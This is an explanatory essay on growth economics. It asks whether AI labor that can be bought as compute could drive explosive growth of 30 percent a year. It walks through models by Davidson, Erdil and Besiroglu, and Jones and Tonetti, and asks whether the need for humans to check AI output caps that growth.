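# Why explosive-growth arguments depend on AI labor that scales with compute

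## What explosive growth is and why human labor has prevented it

Explosive growth means that the world's total economic output grows by about 30 percent a year or more. The term is used mostly in the debate about how artificial intelligence (AI) could affect the economy. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked whether growth might reach the 30 percent threshold before 2100. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, kept that threshold but required output to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a quick rebound from a disaster does not count.

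At 30 percent annual growth, output doubles in about 2.6 years. The World Bank's *Navigating a Cloudy Outlook* projects world growth of 2.5 percent for 2026, a rate at which doubling takes 28 years. After ten years, the world economy would be almost fourteen times as large at the faster rate, compared with 28 percent larger at the slower one. The richest countries show no drift toward the faster rate. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that US growth has held at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years.

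Most economists expect growth to continue much as it has. In a survey that Davidson reviews, every expert thought it 90 percent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average until 2100. The questionnaire gave them twentieth-century growth rates but did not prompt them to consider advanced AI, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would expect if machines could do most human work.

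Over a longer period, growth has accelerated. According to estimates Davidson cites, world economic growth first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400, and 3 percent shortly after 1900. Another tenfold increase, to 30 percent a year, would be explosive growth. Whether to expect that increase depends on why growth sped up in the past and why it then stopped speeding up. The leading explanation centers on human labor.

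### Machines without workers

A production function is a formula that relates what an economy makes to what it has to work with. A common one is

Y = A K^(1−a) L^a

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labor, and A is the level of technology, meaning how much output the economy gets from the same machines and workers. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labor. Erdil and Besiroglu set it at 0.7 in one of their calculations, so 1 percent more labor raises output by about 0.7 percent, and 1 percent more capital raises it by about 0.3 percent.

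If the economy doubles its machines but keeps the same workers and technology, output rises by a factor of 2^0.3, or about 23 percent. Ten times as many machines would only double output. Economists call this diminishing returns, and it happens because past some point the workers are fully occupied with the machines they already run.

Diminishing returns matter for growth because machines come out of output. Each year the economy invests a share s of what it makes, and a share δ of its existing capital wears out:

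change in K = sY − δK

More output means more capital. Davidson calls an input accumulable if its stock grows faster when output rises. Such an input creates a feedback loop in which more output leads to more of the input, which leads to more output.

With labor fixed, though, the loop weakens until growth stops. In the economy with ten times the machines and twice the output, investment has also doubled, but it has to maintain and enlarge a stock ten times as big. New capital per unit of old capital is a fifth of what it was. Eventually all investment goes to replacing what wears out. Robert Solow established this in the 1950s, as Jones (2019) recounts in *Paul Romer*, a review of Romer's work on growth. Jones also presents a simpler model, Y = AK, in which capital has no diminishing returns and the economy grows indefinitely at the rate sA − δ.

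Returns diminish when an economy adds machines without adding workers. If it doubles both, output doubles, because 2^0.3 times 2^0.7 is 2. Economists call this constant returns to scale, and the standard justification is that an identical factory with equivalent workers should produce as much as the original. An economy that could invest in workers as it invests in machines would escape Solow's result, since it would always have enough people to operate the machines. No economy can do that today, because more output pays for better schools and higher wages but does not produce more people. The models that predict explosive growth assume that AI would change this by letting firms buy labor in the form of computing power, or compute.

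### Ideas, and the people who have them

Economies have nevertheless grown for a very long time, and in the formula that growth can only come from A, the technology term.

Any number of people can use an idea at once, such as calculus or the design of a chip, but only one worker can use a given computer at a time. Economists call goods like ideas nonrival, and Romer made this property central to growth theory. Jones points out that one more computer makes one worker more productive, while the code for the first spreadsheet made any number of workers more productive.

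The owner of the copied factory needs new machines and new staff but does not have to invent the product again. Doubling machines and workers therefore doubles output even with the same ideas, and better ideas raise it further. In the formula above, doubling K, L and A together multiplies output by four. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, which means that output rises by a larger proportion than the inputs. If all these inputs could be accumulated, and new ideas did not become too hard to find, each round of the feedback loop would be stronger than the last and the growth rate would rise.

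Ideas, however, also need people. Jones describes their production with a second equation, in which R is the amount of research effort and θ measures how productive it is:

growth rate of A = θ R A^(−β)

The term β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as more are discovered. Romer's original model set it to zero, which implies that a constant number of researchers produces a constant growth rate. But research effort has grown enormously over the past century while the growth rate has stayed flat. Jones cites estimates that research productivity falls by about 5 percent a year.

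If β is above zero, a fixed research workforce yields ever slower progress. For A to grow steadily, R must grow fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, so the long-run growth rate of A equals the growth rate of R divided by β. Jones reports a β of about 3 for the economy as a whole, which means that research effort growing by 3 percent a year would sustain only 1 percent growth in A. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* gives the general rule that long-run growth equals the degree of increasing returns multiplied by the growth rate of research effort.

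The number of people thus limits growth in both production and research. Davidson thinks theories of this kind are about 75 percent likely to explain modern growth. No rival theory clearly explains the same facts better.

### When more output meant more people

For most of history, unlike today, labor was accumulable because higher output increased the population. A better harvest fed more children, and more of them survived to work and come up with new ideas.

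Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model of that world. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, so technology improves faster when there are more people. As Thomas Malthus had argued, population expands until income per head falls back to a fixed level, so better technology eventually supports more people at the same standard of living. Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to its size, so a population twice as large grows twice as fast. In Kremer's table, world population grows by about 0.005 percent a year after 10,000 BCE, by 0.3 percent in the early eighteenth century and by 2 percent in the 1960s.

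A curve like that reaches infinity at a finite date. According to Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that published Davidson's study, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extrapolated it in 1960 to an infinite population in 2026, evidently as a joke.

In the demographic transition, which began around 1880, families in the richer countries had fewer children as their incomes rose, and much of the world later followed. Extra output still made people richer and better educated, but it no longer increased their number. On Davidson's reading, this cut the link from output to population and so broke the feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people produced more ideas. The timing is consistent with this, since growth at the economic frontier stopped accelerating by about 1900.

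The data for the older half of this story are poor. Kremer took many of his figures from a 1978 atlas of world population by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Guinnane, in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, calls the atlas's estimates for most countries before 1500 "little more than guesses". Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's numbers for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an earlier book. He accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but finds that a one-off jump explains the evidence at least as well as ten thousand years of steady acceleration.

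David Roodman, who had fitted his own statistical model to this history, replied to Garfinkel that the argument does not depend on Kremer's exact proportionality. Growth accelerates as long as a larger economy grows faster, even if doubling its size falls far short of doubling its growth rate. His own estimate is about halfway between steady exponential growth and Kremer's rule. He also conceded that the data are very bad, that the economy was larger by 1820 than his model predicted, and that growth may well have sped up in separate episodes.

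Some evidence for Kremer's mechanism does not depend on growth rates. He compared five regions that had no contact with one another and found that their ranking by technology in 1500 matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. Five regions is a very small sample, and Davidson points out that Eurasia may simply have started with better crops and animals.

If Garfinkel is right, the case for explosive growth loses its historical precedent, because the historical record would no longer show the full loop accelerating economic growth over thousands of years. The mathematical argument would remain, because the evidence for diminishing returns to machines and for the dependence of research on researchers comes from modern economies, where the records are far better.

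### A higher level or a higher growth rate

Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether it will lastingly raise growth or only raise the level of output, and the two are easy to confuse in the first few years of data. If an economy grows by 2 percent a year and firms spend five years adopting a tool that makes everyone 10 percent more productive, growth rises to almost 4 percent during those years. Once everyone has the tool, growth returns to 2 percent. Economists call this a level effect because the economy stays 10 percent larger than it would have been without the tool but grows no faster than before.

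Now suppose that something permanently raises growth to 4 percent. After five years the two economies have similar outputs, about 121 and 122. After thirty years the first economy's output is 199 and the second's is 324. A burst of growth from AI would therefore not show which of the two was under way. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the source of the extra growth renews itself, which depends on what can be accumulated.

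### Accounts that someone has to sign

AI labor is the work AI systems do, measured in the hours a skilled person would need to do it. Whether it is accumulable depends on what happens after the AI system finishes.

Suppose an accountant needs 100 hours to prepare a company's annual accounts. An AI system that does the same job, sorting the year's invoices and bank records, entering them in the ledger and drafting the balance sheet, has done 100 hours of AI labor, even though it may need only a few minutes. The labor is autonomous if the company files the result as it stands. An accounting firm can then finish accounts for ten times as many clients by buying ten times the compute.

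More cautiously, the firm may use checked assistance, in which an accountant reviews each draft, compares a sample of the entries with the invoices, follows up on unusual ones and signs. The draft is worth nothing to the client until she signs it. The checking requirement, h, is the number of hours of skilled human time needed per hour of AI labor. If she spends 10 hours reviewing a draft that took 100 hours of AI labor, h is 0.1, so one person can keep up with ten AI workers.

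An accountant who works 2,000 hours a year could prepare 20 sets of accounts by hand, but she can check 200. Buying more compute would not let her check more than that and would only add to the unsigned drafts. To complete more sets, the firm needs another accountant. Training can turn other workers into accountants, but extra output no longer enlarges the population they come from. As long as h stays at 0.1, the gain is a tenfold level effect. If h fell to 0.01, she could check 2,000 sets, and the ceiling would be ten times higher.

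Autonomous AI labor would restore labor to the feedback loop that the demographic transition broke. Checked assistance restores only part of it, because the firm can buy the drafting but still has to find people to check it. Whether the need for these people limits growth, as human labor has so far, depends on whether h can fall fast enough.

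## The case that growth explodes once labor can be bought as compute

The models that predict explosive growth contain no term for checking, which in effect sets h to zero and treats all AI labor as autonomous. Davidson describes an extreme version, in which Google announces robots that can do anything a human worker can, for less money. The economy's labor is then the sum of its people and its robots, and extra output once again increases that labor.

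Several models use this idea to predict growth rates. They differ in where technical progress comes from and how much of it they require. Each includes a step that converts output into labor, and without it each would predict ordinary growth.

### Computers that take over jobs

The economist Robin Hanson published an early model of this kind in 2001, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. In the model, AI is expensive at first and does only the tasks in which it has the greatest advantage over people, but later it does most jobs. According to Davidson, Hanson separated computers from other capital and let their productivity double every two years, in line with Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips. When computers take over all labor, growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to 45 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu put the new rate at about 40 percent and note that it is close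 to the rate at which computing improves, which is 41 percent a year when productivity doubles every two years.

Davidson gives a simpler model, inspired by Hanson's, that makes the reason easier to see. Output depends on capital, labor and a fixed amount of land. Technical progress comes from outside the model and improves only the capital, at a rate g. If capital has weight α and the number of workers is constant, the economy grows in the long run at

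α g / (1 − α)

Suppose capital has a weight of 0.3, labor 0.6 and land 0.1, and capital gets 2 percent better each year. Growth is then about 0.9 percent. If machines take over all the work, labor's weight passes to capital, raising it to 0.9, and growth jumps to 18 percent. Growth rises even though technology improves no faster than before, because each improvement in machines now also enlarges the workforce, and the larger output pays for still more machines.

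Labor can be bought as compute when its weight of 0.6 moves from people to machines. Growth stays at 0.9 percent if none of that weight moves, and is only 3 percent if half of it does. Most of the acceleration comes from automating the last part of the work.

### When output pays for research

In Hanson's model, computers improve on a fixed schedule whatever the economy does. The first model in Erdil and Besiroglu makes technical progress depend on output as well:

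Y = A K^b

growth rate of A = constant × A^(−φ) I^λ

K is everything investment can buy, including the computers that run AI workers. I is the part of output spent on research. The exponent λ measures how strongly technology responds to research spending, and φ, like β in Jones's equation, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Suppose that capital and research spending both rise by 1 percent. The extra capital raises output by b percent. The extra research improves technology until the greater difficulty of finding ideas cancels the extra spending, which happens once A has risen by λ/φ percent. Output has then risen by λ/φ + b percent altogether. If that sum is above 1, output has increased by more than the inputs that produced it. Reinvesting the same share of output then buys a larger percentage increase in inputs in the next round, and growth accelerates. If the sum is below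 1, each round is weaker than the last. The condition for accelerating growth is therefore

λ/φ + b > 1

For the first term, Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who measured how much research effort it takes to raise productivity in the US economy. This is consistent with the β of about 3 that Jones reports, since 0.32 is 1 divided by 3.1. Growth therefore accelerates if b is above 0.68, which is 1 minus 0.32.

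The copied-factory argument suggests b is 1 once the staff can be bought as well, which makes the sum 1.32. But b could be lower if production also depends on something that investment cannot enlarge, such as land. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5 percent of the world's habitable land, so output could increase more than fiftyfold before land ran out, even if nobody learned to use it more efficiently. They think b would have to fall well below existing estimates of returns to scale before growth stopped accelerating.

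In this model, output can be spent on labor in two places. The production equation has no separate L because K includes AI workers, and the research equation uses dollars spent instead of the number of researchers. If production needs human workers again, b drops to the weight of machines alone, about 0.3. The sum is then 0.62, which is too low for growth to accelerate even if AI does all the research. If research needs people too, growth depends on the number of people, as it does today. These numbers then imply long-run growth of about 1.5 percent a year if the population grows by 1 percent a year, and growth that fades to zero if the population is constant.

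Davidson reaches a similar result in a more cautious model that gives land a weight of 0.1 in both production and research. If capital can do everything that labor does, it has a weight of 0.9. A 1 percent improvement in technology then allows the economy to support 10 percent more capital, which raises research effort by 9 percent. Because ideas get harder to find, research effort must rise by about 3 percent to keep technology growing at its old rate. The actual increase is about three times that, so technology grows faster.

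With human workers, capital has a weight of about 0.4. The same 1 percent improvement then supports only 1.7 percent more capital and raises research effort by 0.7 percent, far less than the 3 percent needed, so technology keeps advancing only if the number of human researchers grows. The tipping point is a capital weight of 0.75 in both production and research. Automating research alone would not be enough, because while people still limit production, 1 percent better technology yields at most 1 percent more output to spend on research. Davidson still expects fully automated research to lead to explosive growth, mainly because automated researchers could work out how to automate production.

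Growth can accelerate without being explosive. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, with b and λ both equal to 1, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 18 percent, for example from 3 percent to 3.5. An economy that started at 3 percent growth would take about 120 years to reach 30 percent, and by then its output would be thousands of times as large. For growth to explode within a few decades, it has to be fast soon after AI labor arrives, which depends on what an AI worker costs.

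### The price of an AI worker

The second model in Erdil and Besiroglu has no technical progress at all. A is constant, and output comes from labor and other capital with weights of 0.7 and 0.3:

Y = A L^0.7 K^0.3

change in L = s f Y / c − δL

change in K = s(1 − f)Y − δK

The economy saves a share s of its output and spends a fraction f of those savings on AI workers. Each one costs c dollars and does as much work as one person. c is more like the price of a machine than a yearly wage, because the hardware keeps working until it wears out, which happens at rate δ.

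Labor becomes purchasable in the middle equation, where dividing the money by c gives the number of new workers. Growth is fastest in the long run if 70 percent of savings goes to AI workers, which matches labor's weight in production. To find out how fast, Erdil and Besiroglu choose A so that the formula reproduces the US economy of 2019, with 180 million workers, $70 trillion of capital and $20 trillion of output. If wear is small enough to ignore, growth exceeds 30 percent when

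c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

An economy that saved all its output could pay up to $150,000 for each AI worker, while one that saved a fifth could pay about $15,000.

Their example gets the same $15,000 from two estimates. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith's best guess was that matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations per second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year. The other estimate is that a dollar's worth of hardware performs about 2 × 10^18 operations a year. It is based on Nvidia's H100 chip, which costs about $30,000 and which Erdil and Besiroglu assume runs at 40 percent of its maximum speed for three years. Dividing 3 × 10^22 by 2 × 10^18 gives $15,000. At that price the growth rate is about one and a half times the savings rate, so saving 20 percent yields growth of 30 percent. Western countries have often saved that much, and several East Asian countries have saved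 far more.

Without the middle equation, the same savings go into machines for a fixed number of workers. Saving a fifth of $20 trillion adds 5.7 percent to the capital stock in the first year. Even if no machines wear out, output rises by only 1.7 percent that year and by less each year after. The difference between this and 30 percent growth comes entirely from being able to buy labor.

The example depends heavily on its assumptions about cost. Erdil and Besiroglu mention $30,000 in energy costs over the chip's life, but their figure for operations per dollar matches the price of the chip alone. With energy included, c is about $37,500. They also treat wear as negligible, which is hard to reconcile with a chip that lasts three years. They calculate that if capital and AI workers wore out at 30 percent a year, the required savings rate would double to 40 percent. The other changes in the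 table follow from their formula.

| Assumptions | Cost of an AI worker | Savings rate for 30 percent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $15,000 | 20 percent |
| Energy included | $37,500 | 38 percent |
| Wear of 30 percent a year | $15,000 | 40 percent |
| Energy and wear | $37,500 | 76 percent |
| Energy and wear, after cost halves twice | $9,400 | 29 percent |
| Brain needs 10^16 operations per second | $150,000 | 100 percent |

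No economy saves 76 percent of its output, so with both corrections the example fails at 2023 prices. But Erdil and Besiroglu expect hardware prices to halve about every two and a half years. If the full cost fell that fast, the required savings rate would drop to 29 percent in five years. Their argument is therefore stronger for AI that arrives a decade or two after they wrote.

The estimate of the brain's computing power matters more than either correction. Carlsmith's higher estimate is ten times his best guess, and at that level the economy would have to save all its output. Even the lower figure assumes software that uses computing power as efficiently as the brain does. But c would be lower if software became more efficient than the brain, or if firms copied their best AI workers, which they cannot do with their best employees.

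The estimate also leaves out several other costs and delays. An industrial robot costs around $100,000, and if every AI worker needed one, the required savings rate would be above 80 percent. Heavy demand could also raise chip prices. Data centers and factories take time to build, and an average lag of about three years between saving and working equipment would reduce growth from 30 percent to about 19 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this reduction small compared with their uncertainty about the other numbers.

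The cost also leaves out anyone who checks the work, and adding their wages to c would not make more of them available.

Erdil and Besiroglu themselves raise a different difficulty. If the world's population doubled, output might double too, but nobody would be richer. AI workers consume nothing that counts as output, so if they doubled output, each person would have to consume twice as much. That may be harder without new products. They answer that raising everyone to the living standard of a rich country's wealthiest residents would multiply output many times without any new technology.

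### Does the result rest on a knife edge?

Two months after the first version of Erdil and Besiroglu's paper, the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, published a critique of it and of Davidson's report. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) begins with the simple model Y = AK, in which capital has an exponent of exactly 1. If the exponent is slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually end growth from capital accumulation, and if it is slightly above 1, output becomes infinite in finite time. Economists call this a knife-edge condition. It is a good reason to distrust a forecast, because nobody can measure the exponent precisely enough to know which side of 1 it is on.

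In a model with research, however, the exponent b does not have to be exactly 1. With a research return (λ/φ) of 0.32, growth accelerates for any b above 0.68, and in Davidson's calculation research effort rises three times as fast as required. Davidson also argues that the steady growth most economists expect is the knife-edge case in these models, because growth accelerates if λ/φ + b is above 1, fades if it is below 1, and is steady only if it is exactly 1. He cites a proof by the economist Jakub Growiec that constant growth requires some exact condition in a wide class of models. Some such conditions may have a good explanation. The best candidate for the past century is steady population growth, which is now slowing.

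The objection does apply to the model without technical progress, where the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 add up to exactly 1. But a sum slightly below 1 would slow growth only gradually. If the weights added up to 0.9, growth that began at 40 percent would still be about 32 percent after the economy had increased its inputs tenfold. Diminishing returns would eventually end the boom, but only after several years of explosive growth.

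The Foundation for American Innovation's essay has a stronger argument against the figure of 0.32. It predicts that the return on research will fall toward zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough. b would have to be above 0.84 if the return halved to 0.16, and above 1 if the return reached zero, which would leave no margin. The evidence cannot settle this, because Bloom and his colleagues measured the return while people were doing the research, and nobody has observed an economy in which research effort grows by 30 percent a year.

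The essay also argues that increasing returns in one business need not add up to increasing returns in the whole economy. A pizzeria that spends its profits on making pizza more efficiently may enjoy increasing returns for a while, but people tire of pizza and turn to hamburgers, and ideas about pizza may not help with those. This argument is less of a problem for the estimate of 0.32 than it first appears, because Bloom and his colleagues derived that number from productivity in the whole US economy, so it already includes whatever is lost when demand moves from one product to another.

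In some growth theories, new products absorb the increasing returns. Davidson examined one by Pietro Peretto, in which new firms keep entering the market and spread research spending more thinly. Growth then stays constant without obviously requiring any parameter to take an exact value. But the model also implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population and that a ban on new firms would send output to infinity, and Davidson found both implications implausible. He still gives about a 25 percent chance that income per person in the leading economies will keep growing at about 2 percent a year until 2100.

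In its essay, the Foundation for American Innovation expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, until the economy has absorbed the new technology, but rejects the idea of sustained 30 percent growth.

### A surge from rapid automation

A temporary increase in growth could be explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu's third argument concerns a single large increase in the level of output that happens quickly. It doesn't depend on increasing returns or a permanent rise in the growth rate.

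In this model the economy consists of many tasks that depend on one another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Below 1, the scarcest task limits total output. Suppose AI can do all but a share u of the tasks, and does them so cheaply that their supply is practically unlimited. People then move to the tasks that remain, and output is multiplied by

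(1/u)^(1/(1 − σ))

If a tenth of the tasks remain for people and σ is 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. Workers move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, which each get ten times as many hours, and this raises output tenfold. Output rises by another factor of ten because the automated tasks no longer limit it. If a quarter of the tasks remain and σ is one third, output rises only eightfold.

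Whether growth passes 30 percent also depends on how long automation takes. A hundredfold rise averages 58 percent a year over ten years and 26 percent a year over twenty.

The values of σ are uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on a review of US studies that found a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87. But those studies measured how easily capital replaces labor, and the products of different tasks could be harder to substitute for one another.

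People still do some of the work in this model, but the surge depends on buying labor for the rest. If AI could supply only nine times as much work as people now put into each task, full automation would raise output no more than tenfold. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million AI workers, fewer than the number of people who work in the United States. Without much more hardware, output would not surge even if the software were good enough. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument weaker than their other two.

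### Slow automation, unreliable AI and the authors' confidence

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections, ranging from regulation to the limits of physics. Two of them directly concern whether AI can work without people.

One objection is that automation could be slow because some tasks, probably including physical work, take far more computing power or data to automate than others. Even a ten-thousandfold increase in output, spread evenly over 80 years, would mean growth of only 12 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that a delay that long is implausible. In the most pessimistic estimate they consider, full automation takes ten billion times as much training computation as AI needs to have a noticeable economic effect. They expect better chips, better software and higher spending to close even that gap in 30 to 40 years at most.

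They add that growth would be slow at first and very fast toward the end, because the last tasks to be automated are the most valuable and automating them removes the final bottlenecks. This is a good reply to someone who thinks full automation will come late, but it does not help if some tasks always need people, because then the final bottlenecks remain.

The other objection concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. A company will not give important work to an AI system it cannot trust, however capable the system is. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of language models that invent references. If developers cannot eliminate such errors, people may have to stay involved wherever facts matter. Companies might also build AI systems that make fewer decisions on their own.

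To estimate the effect, they count tasks that need human supervision as tasks that AI cannot do. They think it quite plausible that alignment problems would prevent explosive growth if a quarter of all tasks stayed unautomated and σ were about one third. They regard both values as pessimistic, but concede that alignment problems make a quarter less far-fetched. This method leaves out checked assistance, whose effect on growth depends on h.

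Erdil and Besiroglu judge each of these two objections "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth, which they define as a probability of 10 to 33 percent. If the two were independent, the chance that at least one would prevent it would be 19 to 55 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu think simply multiplying the probabilities overstates the combined risk from several objections, because many of them depend on a low value of σ.

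Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth this century "about as likely as not", or 33 to 66 percent, if AI can do nearly all human work. They think a probability below 20 percent would be unreasonably low, but they also warn against high confidence, because the argument relies on growth models in conditions where nobody has tested them. Davidson gives a probability of more than one third under a similar condition. His estimate for explosive growth by 2100 is about 30 percent, which allows for the possibility that such AI never arrives. Neither he nor Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how likely explosive growth would be if AI could do nearly all the work but people still had to approve the results.

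## The case that human checking caps growth

If people have to approve what AI systems produce, an economy can run short of people to approve it, however much AI labor firms buy. The calculation below illustrates the simplest version of this argument. It does not come from a published model, but it uses the production function from models in which firms can buy labor as compute.

### How much work people can approve

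Let H be the number of skilled hours available for checking each year. Every hour of AI labor uses up h of them, so

usable AI labor ≤ H / h

At h = 0.1, usable AI labor cannot exceed ten times H. Suppose every worker becomes a checker, so the economy goes from H hours of human labor to 10H hours of checked AI labor. If labor has a weight of 0.7 and the capital stock stays the same, output rises by a factor of 10^0.7, or about fivefold. The extra output then pays for more machines and buildings until capital per unit of output returns to its original level. By then, capital, labor and output have all risen tenfold.

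This second stage is slow. With the US figures that Erdil and Besiroglu use, a fivefold jump takes output from $20 trillion to $100 trillion. Saving a fifth of that adds 29 percent to the $70 trillion capital stock in the first year, even before depreciation. This raises output by only about 8 percent, and each later year adds less.

Once capital has caught up, growth depends on the number of checkers and how productive they are. If skilled hours increase by 1 percent a year and h stays at 0.1, usable AI labor also increases by 1 percent a year, no matter how much compute is added. Better technology would still raise output, but it also depends on checkers if AI does the research and people have to check it.

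A tenfold increase is a generous estimate because it assumes that every worker can check AI work. Suppose only a third have the skills and the rest keep working by hand. The economy then gets 3.3 times its old labor from checked AI and 0.7 times from everyone else, for a total of four times. Training more people to check would raise the total toward ten times.

A tenfold increase in less than nine years would still mean average growth of more than 30 percent a year. A fixed checking requirement therefore does not rule out a short burst of explosive growth, but it does prevent the burst from sustaining itself.

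### Spreading the checkers more thinly

The strict case also assumes that firms cannot cut back on checking. A real firm short of accountants would have them check fewer entries in each set of accounts, and would use some of its spare compute to prepare the drafts more carefully. More AI labor would then make up for some of the missing review.

A formula with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 allows for this. Let M be the amount of AI labor, and give checking a weight of 0.1 and AI labor a weight of 0.9:

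effective labor = 1 / (0.1/H + 0.9/M)

In this illustration, effective labor is the amount of labor that counts in production, and it equals H when there is as much AI labor as checking.

| AI labor | Effective labor | Gain from the latest tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| H | 1.0H | |
| 10H | 5.3H | 426 percent |
| 100H | 9.2H | 74 percent |
| 1,000H | 9.9H | 8 percent |
| Unlimited | 10H | |

As M grows, 0.9/M shrinks toward zero and leaves only 0.1/H, so effective labor approaches but never exceeds 10H. More compute always helps a little, but an economy that already has 100H of AI labor could raise its effective labor by only another 9 percent, however much compute it added.

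The height of this ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity. With the same weights, effective labor can never exceed 2.7H if the elasticity is 0.3, but it can approach 1,000H if the elasticity is 0.75. At an elasticity of 1 there is no ceiling. Someone who argues that checking will cap growth at a level that matters this century therefore has to show that AI labor is a poor substitute for human checking, not just that people will always do some checking.

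### Weak links

In the example, checking is what economists call a weak link, a necessary task that improves slowly and holds back everything that depends on it. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, 2026), Jones compares today's desktop computers with those of the 1970s. Each of us has access to 100 million times more transistors, but we are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links.

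Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, try to measure how much weak links matter. In their model, production consists of many tasks that either machines or people can do, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3. Firms automate a task once machines are cheaper than people. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so there is no immediate gain. The gain comes in later years because machines improve faster than people do.

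Jones and Tonetti estimate that in the US private business sector since 1950, the productivity of machines at a given task has grown 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of people. If machines had kept improving at that rate but had taken over no more tasks after 1950, they estimate that the economy would have lost 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. This is the part of economic growth that extra capital and labor do not explain. Better machines would have added little to growth because people would still have done all the remaining tasks at nearly the old pace.

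Jones and Tonetti also derive a limit on what automation can achieve. If a group of tasks that accounts for a share s of GDP becomes infinitely productive, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity between tasks. Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 percent if σ is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti attribute a third of GDP to cognitive labor, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer. If AI did all of that work with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by less than a fifth at their preferred σ of 0.3. It would rise by half at 0.5 and more than triple at 0.75. The ceiling in the table above is the same formula with s at 0.9 and σ at 0.5.

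These gains look small because they are calculated with everything else held fixed. Office workers whose jobs disappeared would look for other work. If all of them moved into physical jobs and doubled the labor there, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be closer to 50 percent than to 20. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for a surge from rapid automation gives larger numbers because it includes this shift of workers.

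### How slowly weak links disappear

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends part of its output on new ideas, which make machines better. Better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, which leads to more ideas. The same feedback loop produces explosive growth in other models, but it works slowly in this one.

If machines throughout the economy keep improving at the rate they have in private business, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. In a second, deliberately extreme version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer sector, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth then starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030, and explodes around 2060, once machines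 have taken over the last human tasks.

Growth in the very long run depends on whether any human tasks remain. If people always have to do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to a rate based on how fast people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. In the version based on private business, however, the two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Growth stays low this century in both cases because machines take over the remaining tasks slowly.

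Critics of the paper focus on this timing. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement about AI and growth to economists treating bottlenecks as a serious constraint. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario at 13 percent by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti are willing to consider.

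The historical estimates are also fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines took over in which year, a step they call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, their lower bound on the gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Changing σ matters less. With σ at 0.1, freezing automation in 1950 would still have eliminated 57 percent of productivity growth. They describe all their numbers as preliminary.

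A further difficulty for the argument about checking is that the need for checking grows with the amount of AI labor, unlike the need for the human tasks that Jones and Tonetti have in mind. Those tasks include running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. When accounting firms buy more compute, the economy does not need more kindergarten teachers, but it may well need more accountants to review the drafts. Checking could be a tighter constraint than an ordinary weak link, or a much looser one if AI labor can replace part of the review. We cannot tell which from the elasticity of 0.3, because it describes how well one task makes up for another across the economy.

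### When checking costs more than the work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build their model around checking itself, which they call verification. Each task in it has two costs:

cost to automate = difficulty / (compute × knowledge)

cost to verify = wage × feedback time / experience

The cost to automate a task falls whenever firms add compute or collect more data about how to do it, but the cost to verify the work depends on people. Feedback time, which is how long a mistake takes to become apparent, may be milliseconds for a coding error and years for a venture capital investment. Experience shortens the wait, because an expert can often tell early that something will go wrong.

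This cost is broader than h, which counts only hours of work. An accountant may spend ten hours reviewing accounts and then remain responsible for them for several years. Catalini and colleagues count the whole period, because whoever signs has to be paid for carrying the risk, so a task can be too expensive to verify even if reviewing it takes only an afternoon.

Firms use AI for a task when automating it costs less than a worker's wage. They can afford to verify it when the cost to verify is below a budget that depends on the value of the task and on what the firm would have to pay for a failure. The two conditions divide all work into four zones:

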